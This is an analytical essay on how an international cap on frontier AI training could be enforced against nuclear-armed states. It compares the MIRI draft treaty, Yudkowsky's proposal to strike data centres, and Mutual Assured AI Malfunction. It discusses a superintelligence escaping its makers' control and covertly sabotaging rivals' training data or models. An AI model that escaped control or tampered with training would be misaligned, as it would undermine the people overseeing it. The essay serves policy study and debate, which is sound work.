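# Enforcing AI limits against nuclear-armed great powers

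## Why nuclear-armed states are the hard case for AI limits

An international limit on artificial intelligence would be hardest to enforce against a nuclear-armed state that publicly refused to comply. Suppose that most governments have agreed to ban the training of AI systems above a certain size. The government of a nuclear-armed state then announces that it will train a larger one, names the data centre and the month training will start, and dares the others to stop it. Other governments would already know about the plan, so the remaining question is what they could do to a country that could answer an attack by destroying their cities.

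No government has yet faced this choice, because as of the end of 2026 there is no binding international limit on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The United States and China held talks on AI in 2026 but have not agreed on one. The limits proposed so far usually apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### What a limit would restrict

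Developers train an AI system by running large amounts of data through a mathematical model and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. This takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so a limit can cap the FLOP used in any single run.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose two thresholds for training compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence built under present conditions a threat to human survival. Under their draft treaty, states would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and American and Chinese inspectors would monitor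 them on site. Either country's inspectors could withhold consent. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. A state that defied the draft's limit would not need a scientific breakthrough, because it would be resuming training that companies had done routinely.

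A ceiling on training has little effect unless someone knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would therefore require states to keep every large cluster in a declared, monitored facility. They define "large" as anything above the capacity of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24. Unmonitored clusters could still exceed the ceiling in principle, but too slowly to be of much use.

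The draft also covers research, which makes it more intrusive than a simple cap on computing. Better algorithms have historically cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had earlier taken about nine times as much compute, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable systems. "Prohibited development" therefore means any AI training or research that an agreement forbids.

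### Secret cheating and open defiance

Any such agreement has to be verified and enforced. Verification means establishing whether a state is keeping to the limit, and enforcement means what others do to stop or punish a state that is not. Much of the MIRI draft concerns verification, including registers of chips, inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and intelligence work by the United States and China. These measures are all aimed at a state that hides what it is doing.

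Inspectors can do much less about a state that openly pursues prohibited development. They might still tell enforcers how far a project had got and which buildings mattered, but they could not stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They turn to export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions for overt violations, and then to other ways of disrupting the project.

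A state can arrive at open defiance by withdrawing lawfully, by declaring a breach, or by never joining. Nuclear arms control offers a parallel for each:

- **Lawful withdrawal.** Treaties often let a party leave after giving notice. North Korea joined the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.
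- **Declared breach.** A government may stay in an agreement on paper while announcing that it will no longer carry out some of its duties. Russia came close to this in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without using the treaty's withdrawal clause.
- **Never joining.** India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

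Enforcers have a stronger legal and diplomatic case against a state that breaches an agreement than against one that never joined, which can object that it never accepted the limits. The MIRI draft would give that objection little weight. Only parties could own or operate chips capable of dangerous training, and each party would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in states outside the agreement.

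Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, despite four failures. They do not think an AI agreement could survive even one, because they judge a single superintelligence built outside it to be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could tolerate more failures, and would have less reason to take great risks to enforce the agreement.

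The draft's own institutions could also do little against its leading members. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block any measure against itself. If one of them defied the limit, enforcement would fall to the other and whatever states were willing to join it.

### What nuclear weapons change

Governments can punish a state that breaks an agreement in many ways, and against most states they can ultimately use force. Nuclear deterrence makes that last option doubtful against a nuclear-armed state. A government deters an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that retaliation would outweigh anything the attack could gain. Nuclear retaliation could be so destructive that even a small chance of it may be enough to deter an attack.

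That threat is most credible when a state has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Governments get it by putting missiles on submarines or moving them around on land, so that an enemy cannot count on destroying them all at once. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported in 2026 that submarine-based systems have been proliferating, especially among the four nuclear-armed states in the Indo-Pacific. Even a large first strike cannot make an enforcer safe from a state with a secure second-strike capability.

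An enforcer would be far more likely to begin with a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles aimed at a data centre. The worry is that the conflict could then escalate, growing in violence or scope, and above all that it could turn nuclear. Each side might answer the other's last move with a slightly larger one, even if neither wanted a nuclear war at the start. A government can also escalate because it misreads an attack. SIPRI lists the growing overlap of nuclear and conventional forces, missiles in particular, among the most destabilising current developments. A government that sees a missile coming may be unable to tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional.

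Strategists also distinguish preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a danger the attacker expects later, from pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an imminent one. Bombing a data centre during a training run would usually be preventive, because the AI system the attacker feared would not yet exist and might never work as its builders hoped. The state under attack, however, would face an immediate danger from missiles landing on its territory.

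Enforcers can make deterrent threats too. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to hurt the actor afterwards, for example with sanctions that outlast the training run. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so a government sees no point in starting. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a small number of known facilities partly for this reason, since others could watch such sites more easily and, if necessary, disable them. But a threat to disable a facility deters only if the state that owns it believes others would carry it out, and its nuclear weapons give it a reason to doubt that.

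### How compute is divided among the nine

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The first five hold permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, where each can veto action against itself.

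AI compute is distributed very differently from nuclear warheads. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The other seven nuclear-armed states share the remaining 18 percent or so with the rest of the world, including Japan, Germany and the Gulf monarchies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier found similar shares for March 2025, about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, though its dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity.

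The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in its comparison as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or about 12 percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world, so smuggling does not seem to change the general picture. Chinese customers also use chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate, but a government openly defying AI limits could hardly count on keeping that access.

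Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The United States, which most plans need as an enforcer, is therefore also the country best equipped to defy a limit.

China is not far behind the frontier despite its smaller stock of AI chips. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more". He said they probably keep up through a mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing abroad and training on the outputs of American systems.

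Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but is a minor power in AI. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes Russian systems such as GigaChat as niche products for the domestic market, especially the state sector. Russia also depends heavily on China for AI hardware. The share of China and Hong Kong in Russia's imports of AI processors and other advanced parts rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 92 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data reported in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*.

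France and India plan to have more AI computing capacity than they have now. In May 2025 Epoch AI described France's role in large AI clusters as marginal, but it listed a French campus with close to 500,000 advanced chips planned for 2028 and a one-gigawatt data centre planned by India's Reliance Industries for 2027. The Indian government's programme started in 2024 with about 34,000 AI processors, according to ORF Middle East. Britain, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea do not alter the balance. An August 2026 chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models.

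Countries other than the United States and China could also break a limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Going beyond the present frontier takes far more compute, and nobody knows how much superintelligence would need. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing a halt elsewhere, they guess the next contender would probably need a couple of years. The United States and China therefore come first in any plan for limits, and other countries become more important the longer a halt has to last.

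### Five positions and three questions

Proposals for dealing with open defiance fall into five broad positions. The first is that states should agree in advance that they may attack a prohibited project if milder pressure fails, which the MIRI draft provides for under the name Protective Actions. The second is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states would need no treaty and would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The third is economic pressure through choke points, which are stages of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. The fourth is that the strongest powers will respect only a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because it would be worse off breaking it. The fifth is that binding limits may never come, and that governments should prepare to live without them.

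Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether an attack on AI facilities would lead to nuclear war. Those who favour force or sabotage have to believe that the risk is low enough to accept, or that the alternative is worse. The second is whether enforcement could work in time, since sanctions and chip embargoes may take years to have an effect while a training run may take months. The third is whether the United States and China want limits at all, and whether the limits would last once one of them thought it could win by abandoning them.

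## Force as an agreed last resort

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in TIME magazine that governments should stop all large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and should be ready to attack a country that continued them. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over time, tracking of every AI chip sold, and no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to declare publicly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

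Vice objected in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complained that critics had misquoted him as wanting to use nuclear weapons on data centres. He wrote that a conventional missile would be enough, and that it would be used only after diplomacy had failed.

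### Why the threat has to cover everyone

The case for force depends on its supporters' expectation that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control and kill people everywhere, wherever it was built. On that view, stopping most of the work achieves little. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. So the ban has to hold in every country, including those willing to defy it. Exempting nuclear-armed states would leave at least 82 percent of the world's AI compute outside the ban, on Epoch AI's figures, and would stop only the countries least able to build a superintelligence.

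Yudkowsky compares the threat of force against AI projects to ordinary law enforcement. States back their tax laws with force, but people who pay their taxes have no reason to fear it. He wants any government to be able to predict when force would be used against AI projects and avoid it by keeping to the limit, which requires blunt warnings. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for a conciliatory attitude, and he thinks Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. On this view, a vague threat is more dangerous than a plain one because the enforcer is more likely to have to carry it out.

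Yudkowsky applies this to North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If its government stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since its leaders probably know how that would end for them, but he would accept the risk. He argues that if fear of one country's arsenal stopped enforcement, that country could wreck an arrangement that protects everyone on Earth.

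Two draft treaties turn this into legal text. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, the MIRI draft of November 2025, has nearly the same articles on disputes, force and withdrawal, but gives different countries the power to decide.

### From complaint to strike

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party can complain that another is breaking the agreement by notifying the accused government, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who runs the agreement's technical body. The accused government then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and shortened it because AI changes quickly.

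A dissatisfied party can go to the Executive Council and can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approves the visit, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. If a country defies the agreement openly, much of this is unnecessary, though the complaint would still put the dispute on record and start the formal deadlines.

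If the Council finds a violation, its main options are to require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the project.

Article XII lets any party act without waiting for that recommendation once there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to start. Parties do not have to prove that a government is aiming at superintelligence, because the draft defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build it. A government that announced a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3, would therefore meet the test.

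Milder measures are supposed to come before force. The article lists trade restrictions and sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, started with a milder step, extra inspections like those Iran accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. But the draft sets no minimum period for any of these measures to work, and a party can skip them in an emergency or when time is short. A state facing a training run that might finish within months could nearly always claim that time was short.

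Protective Actions themselves range from cyberattacks that sabotage the project to seizing chips, disabling a facility and destroying hardware by military force. The draft limits how a state may use them:

- **Aims.** The action must be necessary, proportionate and directed only at stopping superintelligence. A state may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a regime, and must limit harm to civilians where practical.
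- **Public statement.** At the start, or as soon as security allows, the attacker must explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, set out the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they are met.
- **Stopping.** The action ends when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, when someone verifies that the chips or other key assets have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.
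- **No reprisals.** Parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, an act of aggression or a justification for force, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions.

The Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary, excessive or badly targeted, it can use its Article XI powers against the state that carried it out.

Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. This stretches the law a long way, because Article 51 refers to self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for attacking a country outside an agreement. A reader of a reposted copy of his TIME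 article objected that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had sanctioned it. The reader knew of no treaty permitting force against a non-member unless that country attacks first. Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to raise the legal objection against one another, but they could not waive it for a country that never signed.

### When the violator is the United States or China

Because the MIRI draft's Executive Council works by consensus, either of its two founding members could use its vote to protect itself. If China openly began a prohibited training run, the United States could file a complaint, and China would have five days to explain itself. China could then refuse consent to a challenge inspection. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, which would prevent the Council from ordering it to surrender chips, calling for sanctions or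 recommending force. China would also have a veto over the technical body. The voting rules don't remove an accused member's vote, and an amendment to do so would itself need consensus.

Article XII lets a party use force on its own evidence and leaves the review until later, so the veto cannot block an attack. The United States could also impose sanctions on its own. But China could deny it the Council's backing, which might have persuaded reluctant countries to join the sanctions. The draft therefore makes collective pressure on a founding member hard to organise while leaving each state free to attack, even though pressure is meant to come before force.

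The checks that follow a strike would also weaken. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, the United States could block a Council finding that it had gone too far, and China could block a finding that the strike was justified. Either could veto the technical body's certification that the forbidden work had ended. In practice the American government might decide for itself whether the attack was proportionate and when to stop.

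The draft on the book's website handles this better on paper. Its 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected with geographical balance in mind. It approves inspections and finds violations by majority vote, so with every member present, eight votes could overrule China or the United States. The vote would give enforcers a verdict from a body the violator had agreed to join, which other governments could cite when they cut off trade, though it would not make a nuclear-armed government open its data centre.

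Getting the strongest powers to accept such a Council is difficult. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if an agreement serves their interests. They gave the United States and China control because no AI agreement could work without both. A veto probably makes the two governments more willing to sign an agreement but harder to hold to it.

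### Leaving the agreement

A government that wants to build superintelligence could try to leave lawfully. Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During that year, it must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It would have to transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions if it resumed work on dangerous AI.

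A state that followed these withdrawal rules would no longer be much of a threat. A state that meant to race ahead would have every reason to keep its chips and ignore the rules, openly breaching the agreement instead of withdrawing lawfully. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, noting that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed.

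They mention stronger barriers that they chose to leave out. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. New chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Countries could also put their most important AI facilities in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Any of these might spare an enforcer from firing missiles at a nuclear power. But the barriers would have to survive tampering by the government that owned the chips, and Scher said in his talk that current chips have serious security problems against such an opponent.

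The draft also leaves AI chips intact, which shortens the time a defiant state would need to exceed the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and a willingness to enforce the limits to compensate for the shorter time.

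The promise not to retaliate is weakest here. A state that never joined has made no such promise, and one that has withdrawn is no longer bound by it. A state that stays in while openly breaking the ban on training has already broken a more important promise, so there is little reason to expect it to keep this one while under missile attack. It could also argue that the clause covers only "measured" actions and that the strike was not measured. The clause would be more useful with other states. If France or India had agreed in advance that such a strike was not aggression, the target would find it harder to win their support or persuade them to punish the attacker.

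### The enforcer's choice in numbers

Whether a strike makes sense depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the forbidden project will end in catastrophe if nobody attacks it, *e* the chance that a strike prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and *q* the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. Suppose for now that either disaster would cause the same loss, *L*.

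If the enforcer does nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If it strikes, some of the AI danger remains, giving an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, and the risk of war adds *qL*. The strike is the better choice when

*p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *qL* < *pL*,

which simplifies to *q* < *p* × *e*. The table gives the highest nuclear risk that would still justify a strike.

| Chance of AI catastrophe (*p*) | Strike works 20% of the time | Strike works 50% of the time | Strike works 80% of the time |
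|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's TIME article made the same point without the algebra. He thought nearly everyone would reject the proposals if the danger from AI were about 1 percent and nearly everyone would support them if it were above 50 percent, and he put his own estimate near the bottom of that range. If a strike works half the time, raising the estimated danger from 1 percent to 50 percent raises the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 0.5 percent to 25 percent. People who disagree this much about AI will disagree about force even if they agree about how nuclear states behave.

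Published estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They also cite computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 estimated a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

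These figures cover the future of AI as a whole, so an enforcer could not use them as *p* for one project. Dozens of existing models were trained with at least as much compute as a single run just above 10^24 FLOP would use. The chance that this run would cause a catastrophe is close to zero, and so is the nuclear risk worth taking to stop it. The case for a strike has to be based on the larger systems that the project would go on to build. Early on, the danger from the project is uncertain and there may still be time for sanctions. The enforcer would learn more by waiting, but would risk striking after the dangerous system exists.

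The assumption of equal losses matters as much as the probabilities. If an AI catastrophe would be *k* times as bad as a nuclear war, the condition becomes *q* < *k* × *p* × *e*. Suppose the danger from AI (*p*) is 10 percent and a strike works half the time (*e*). If AI would kill everyone and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, then *k* is 2 when only people alive today count, and the acceptable nuclear risk doubles from 5 to 10 percent. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might put *k* at 20 or more. At 20, the limit reaches 100 percent, so even certain nuclear war would be no worse than leaving the project alone. This helps explain why Yudkowsky could rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

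The acceptable risk falls if the likely harm from AI is smaller than extinction. An enforcer might mainly fear that a rival will gain a lasting military advantage. If that would be a fifth as bad as a nuclear war, the acceptable risk in the same example falls to 1 percent.

A strike may also only delay the project. Suppose it has an even chance of causing a two-year delay, and that researchers would use those years to reduce the danger from AI from 10 percent to 8 percent. The strike then reduces the danger by one percentage point on average. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the AI disaster, the strike is worthwhile only if its risk of causing one is below 1 percent. If researchers make no progress on safety in those two years, the only benefit is the delay.

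The target might rebuild, and the enforcer would then have to strike again. If each attack carried an independent 2 percent risk of nuclear war, five attacks would carry a combined risk of about 9.6 percent. An enforcer that judges each strike separately, and accepts any risk below 5 percent, could therefore approve all five and take a total risk of almost twice that limit.

These calculations leave out smaller harms, including a conventional war and the probable collapse of the agreement. They also compare a strike with doing nothing. If sanctions or negotiation would remove half the danger without a strike, the enforcer should use only the remaining half as *p*, which halves the nuclear risk worth taking.

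### Whether the threat is believable

The leaders of a nuclear-armed state will believe a threat to strike only if they think the enforcer puts the risk of nuclear war (*q*) below the danger from the project (*p*) times the chance that a strike works (*e*). Suppose American officials think the danger from a Chinese project is about 1 percent and that a strike has an even chance of working. Their threat is a bluff unless they believe that bombing China carries less than a 0.5 percent risk of nuclear war. China's leaders would have good reason to test the threat. They might also refuse because giving in to one ultimatum could invite another. The American government would then have to risk its own cities or show that its threat was empty.

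Such an agreement would presumably exist only if its leading members had come to fear superintelligence, and that fear would make their threats against other countries more credible. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. If either country later joined and then defied the limit, its leaders would probably have concluded that the danger was smaller than they had thought, or that they could control it. They might expect the other government to have similar doubts.

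The precedents in the MIRI draft do not settle whether governments would use force against a nuclear-armed power, because the countries attacked, Iraq and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes both countries carried out on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing campaign that followed Iraq's failure to comply with UN weapons inspections. Whatever the attacks achieved, they show that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. The draft's example of a country with nuclear weapons is North Korea, and the Security Council responded to its 2006 nuclear test with sanctions.

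Yudkowsky and Soares answer the wider objection in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website. They think people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, a bet some leader might take. In their view, the real prospect is near-certain death, and a government that understood this would want to join the ban and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win. A reckless leader who still went ahead would face a coalition that might include the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, all convinced that their own survival was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares think that saving humanity would justify even a war if such a country escalated after a limited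 strike.

This argument gives good reason to expect few violations if leaders agree that superintelligence would kill everyone. It is less useful for dealing with the violations that would still occur. A government that openly defies the limit most likely rejects that claim or thinks it can avoid the danger. Its leaders would see an attack on their data centre as an attempt to keep their country weak, and would have no special reason to hold back from retaliating. North Korea's restraint is also weaker evidence than it seems. The country has not started a nuclear war, but nobody has tested how it would respond to missiles hitting a site its leaders valued.

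The coalition might still deter North Korea, which has a small arsenal and would face both superpowers. But if China defied the limit, the coalition would lose one of its strongest members, and the remaining members would be threatening a state that could destroy their cities in return. Yudkowsky expects North Korea to hold back because a nuclear war would end badly for it, but the same fear would give the United States a strong reason not to attack China.

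## Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Rival governments might restrain one another's AI projects without a treaty, because each would rather sabotage the other's project than let it succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which whoever attacks first can expect to be destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They predict that states will behave this way by default, and they recommend it provided that governments take steps to make it less dangerous.

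### Why a rival would act

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including missile defences that undermined its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Other governments could not rely on its promises. Russia, they write, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes. And if the country lost control of its superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger anyway.

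A rival therefore has reason to act before the project succeeds, even if it has no hope of winning the race. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and colleagues named Vladimir Putin as a leader with little chance of getting the technology first. They expected that he and Xi Jinping "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power was imminent.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. They distinguish recursion from present practice, in which AI helps human researchers, and treat an attempt at it as a bid for dominance.

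MAIM would therefore forbid less than the MIRI draft treaty. It sets no limit on training compute, and two powers that advanced slowly and at the same pace might both reach superintelligence without giving each other a reason to attack.

### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder. Espionage comes first, since a government has to know what to disrupt. Next is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker might tamper with the training data or the model so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, a government could turn to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant. Physical attacks on data centres come after that, followed by wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an otherwise critical essay, points out that a ladder gives the target a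 chance to back down at each step. The attacker can also see whether the milder methods were enough.

Several measures are supposed to keep this from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also allow some inspection of their projects, possibly carried out in part by AI systems, so that no government had to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone.

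The oddest proposed measure is for governments to avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. Each side would deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to attack. A nuclear precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

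### Why it seems to suit nuclear powers

MAIM avoids most of the obstacles that a treaty would face when a great power defied it. It has no council where China or the United States could veto a finding against itself, and no withdrawal clause for a government to use or ignore. A state can sabotage a rival without getting permission from anyone or proving its case. The enforcers would also have nuclear weapons, so a target that answered sabotage with a nuclear strike would have to expect one in return.

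The lower steps of the ladder are familiar too. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. They also think frontier AI is an easy target for now. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

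Even a nuclear power with little AI could sabotage its rivals' projects. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) But Russia has so few advanced AI projects that an American threat to wreck them in return would carry little weight, so the United States would have to deter it some other way. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

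They don't see MAIM as a long-term substitute for agreements. They think wary governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that mutual sabotage would provide a way to do this before any treaty existed.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's country as a whole | The rival's AI project, and other targets only at the top of the ladder |
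| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has the AI it is trying to build |
| Evidence | Missiles in flight or nuclear explosions | Intelligence about what a rival's AI systems can do and what they are doing |
| How it deters | Punishment: the attacker would lose more than it could gain | Mainly denial: the project would probably fail |
| What stays vulnerable | Both populations | Both countries' AI projects |

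The difference in timing has the largest consequences. A government with second-strike capability can wait in a crisis. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence is less able to wait, because it may lose its chance to act once the system works. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Peace under MAD depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a normal part of the system.

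Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it matters much. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that sabotage does not have to be retaliation and can deter even if nobody finds out who did it. They also consider MAIM's task easier, because it only has to hold off a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, whereas MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. Like the precedents in the MIRI draft, however, the Iranian case involves a country without nuclear weapons.

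### Knowing when the line has been crossed

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's project at the right moment has to know when that moment has come. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the first published critique from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that governments could know this. They expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what it saw, and feared the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

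AI systems improve in small steps, whereas a nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country can approach superintelligence through increases that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

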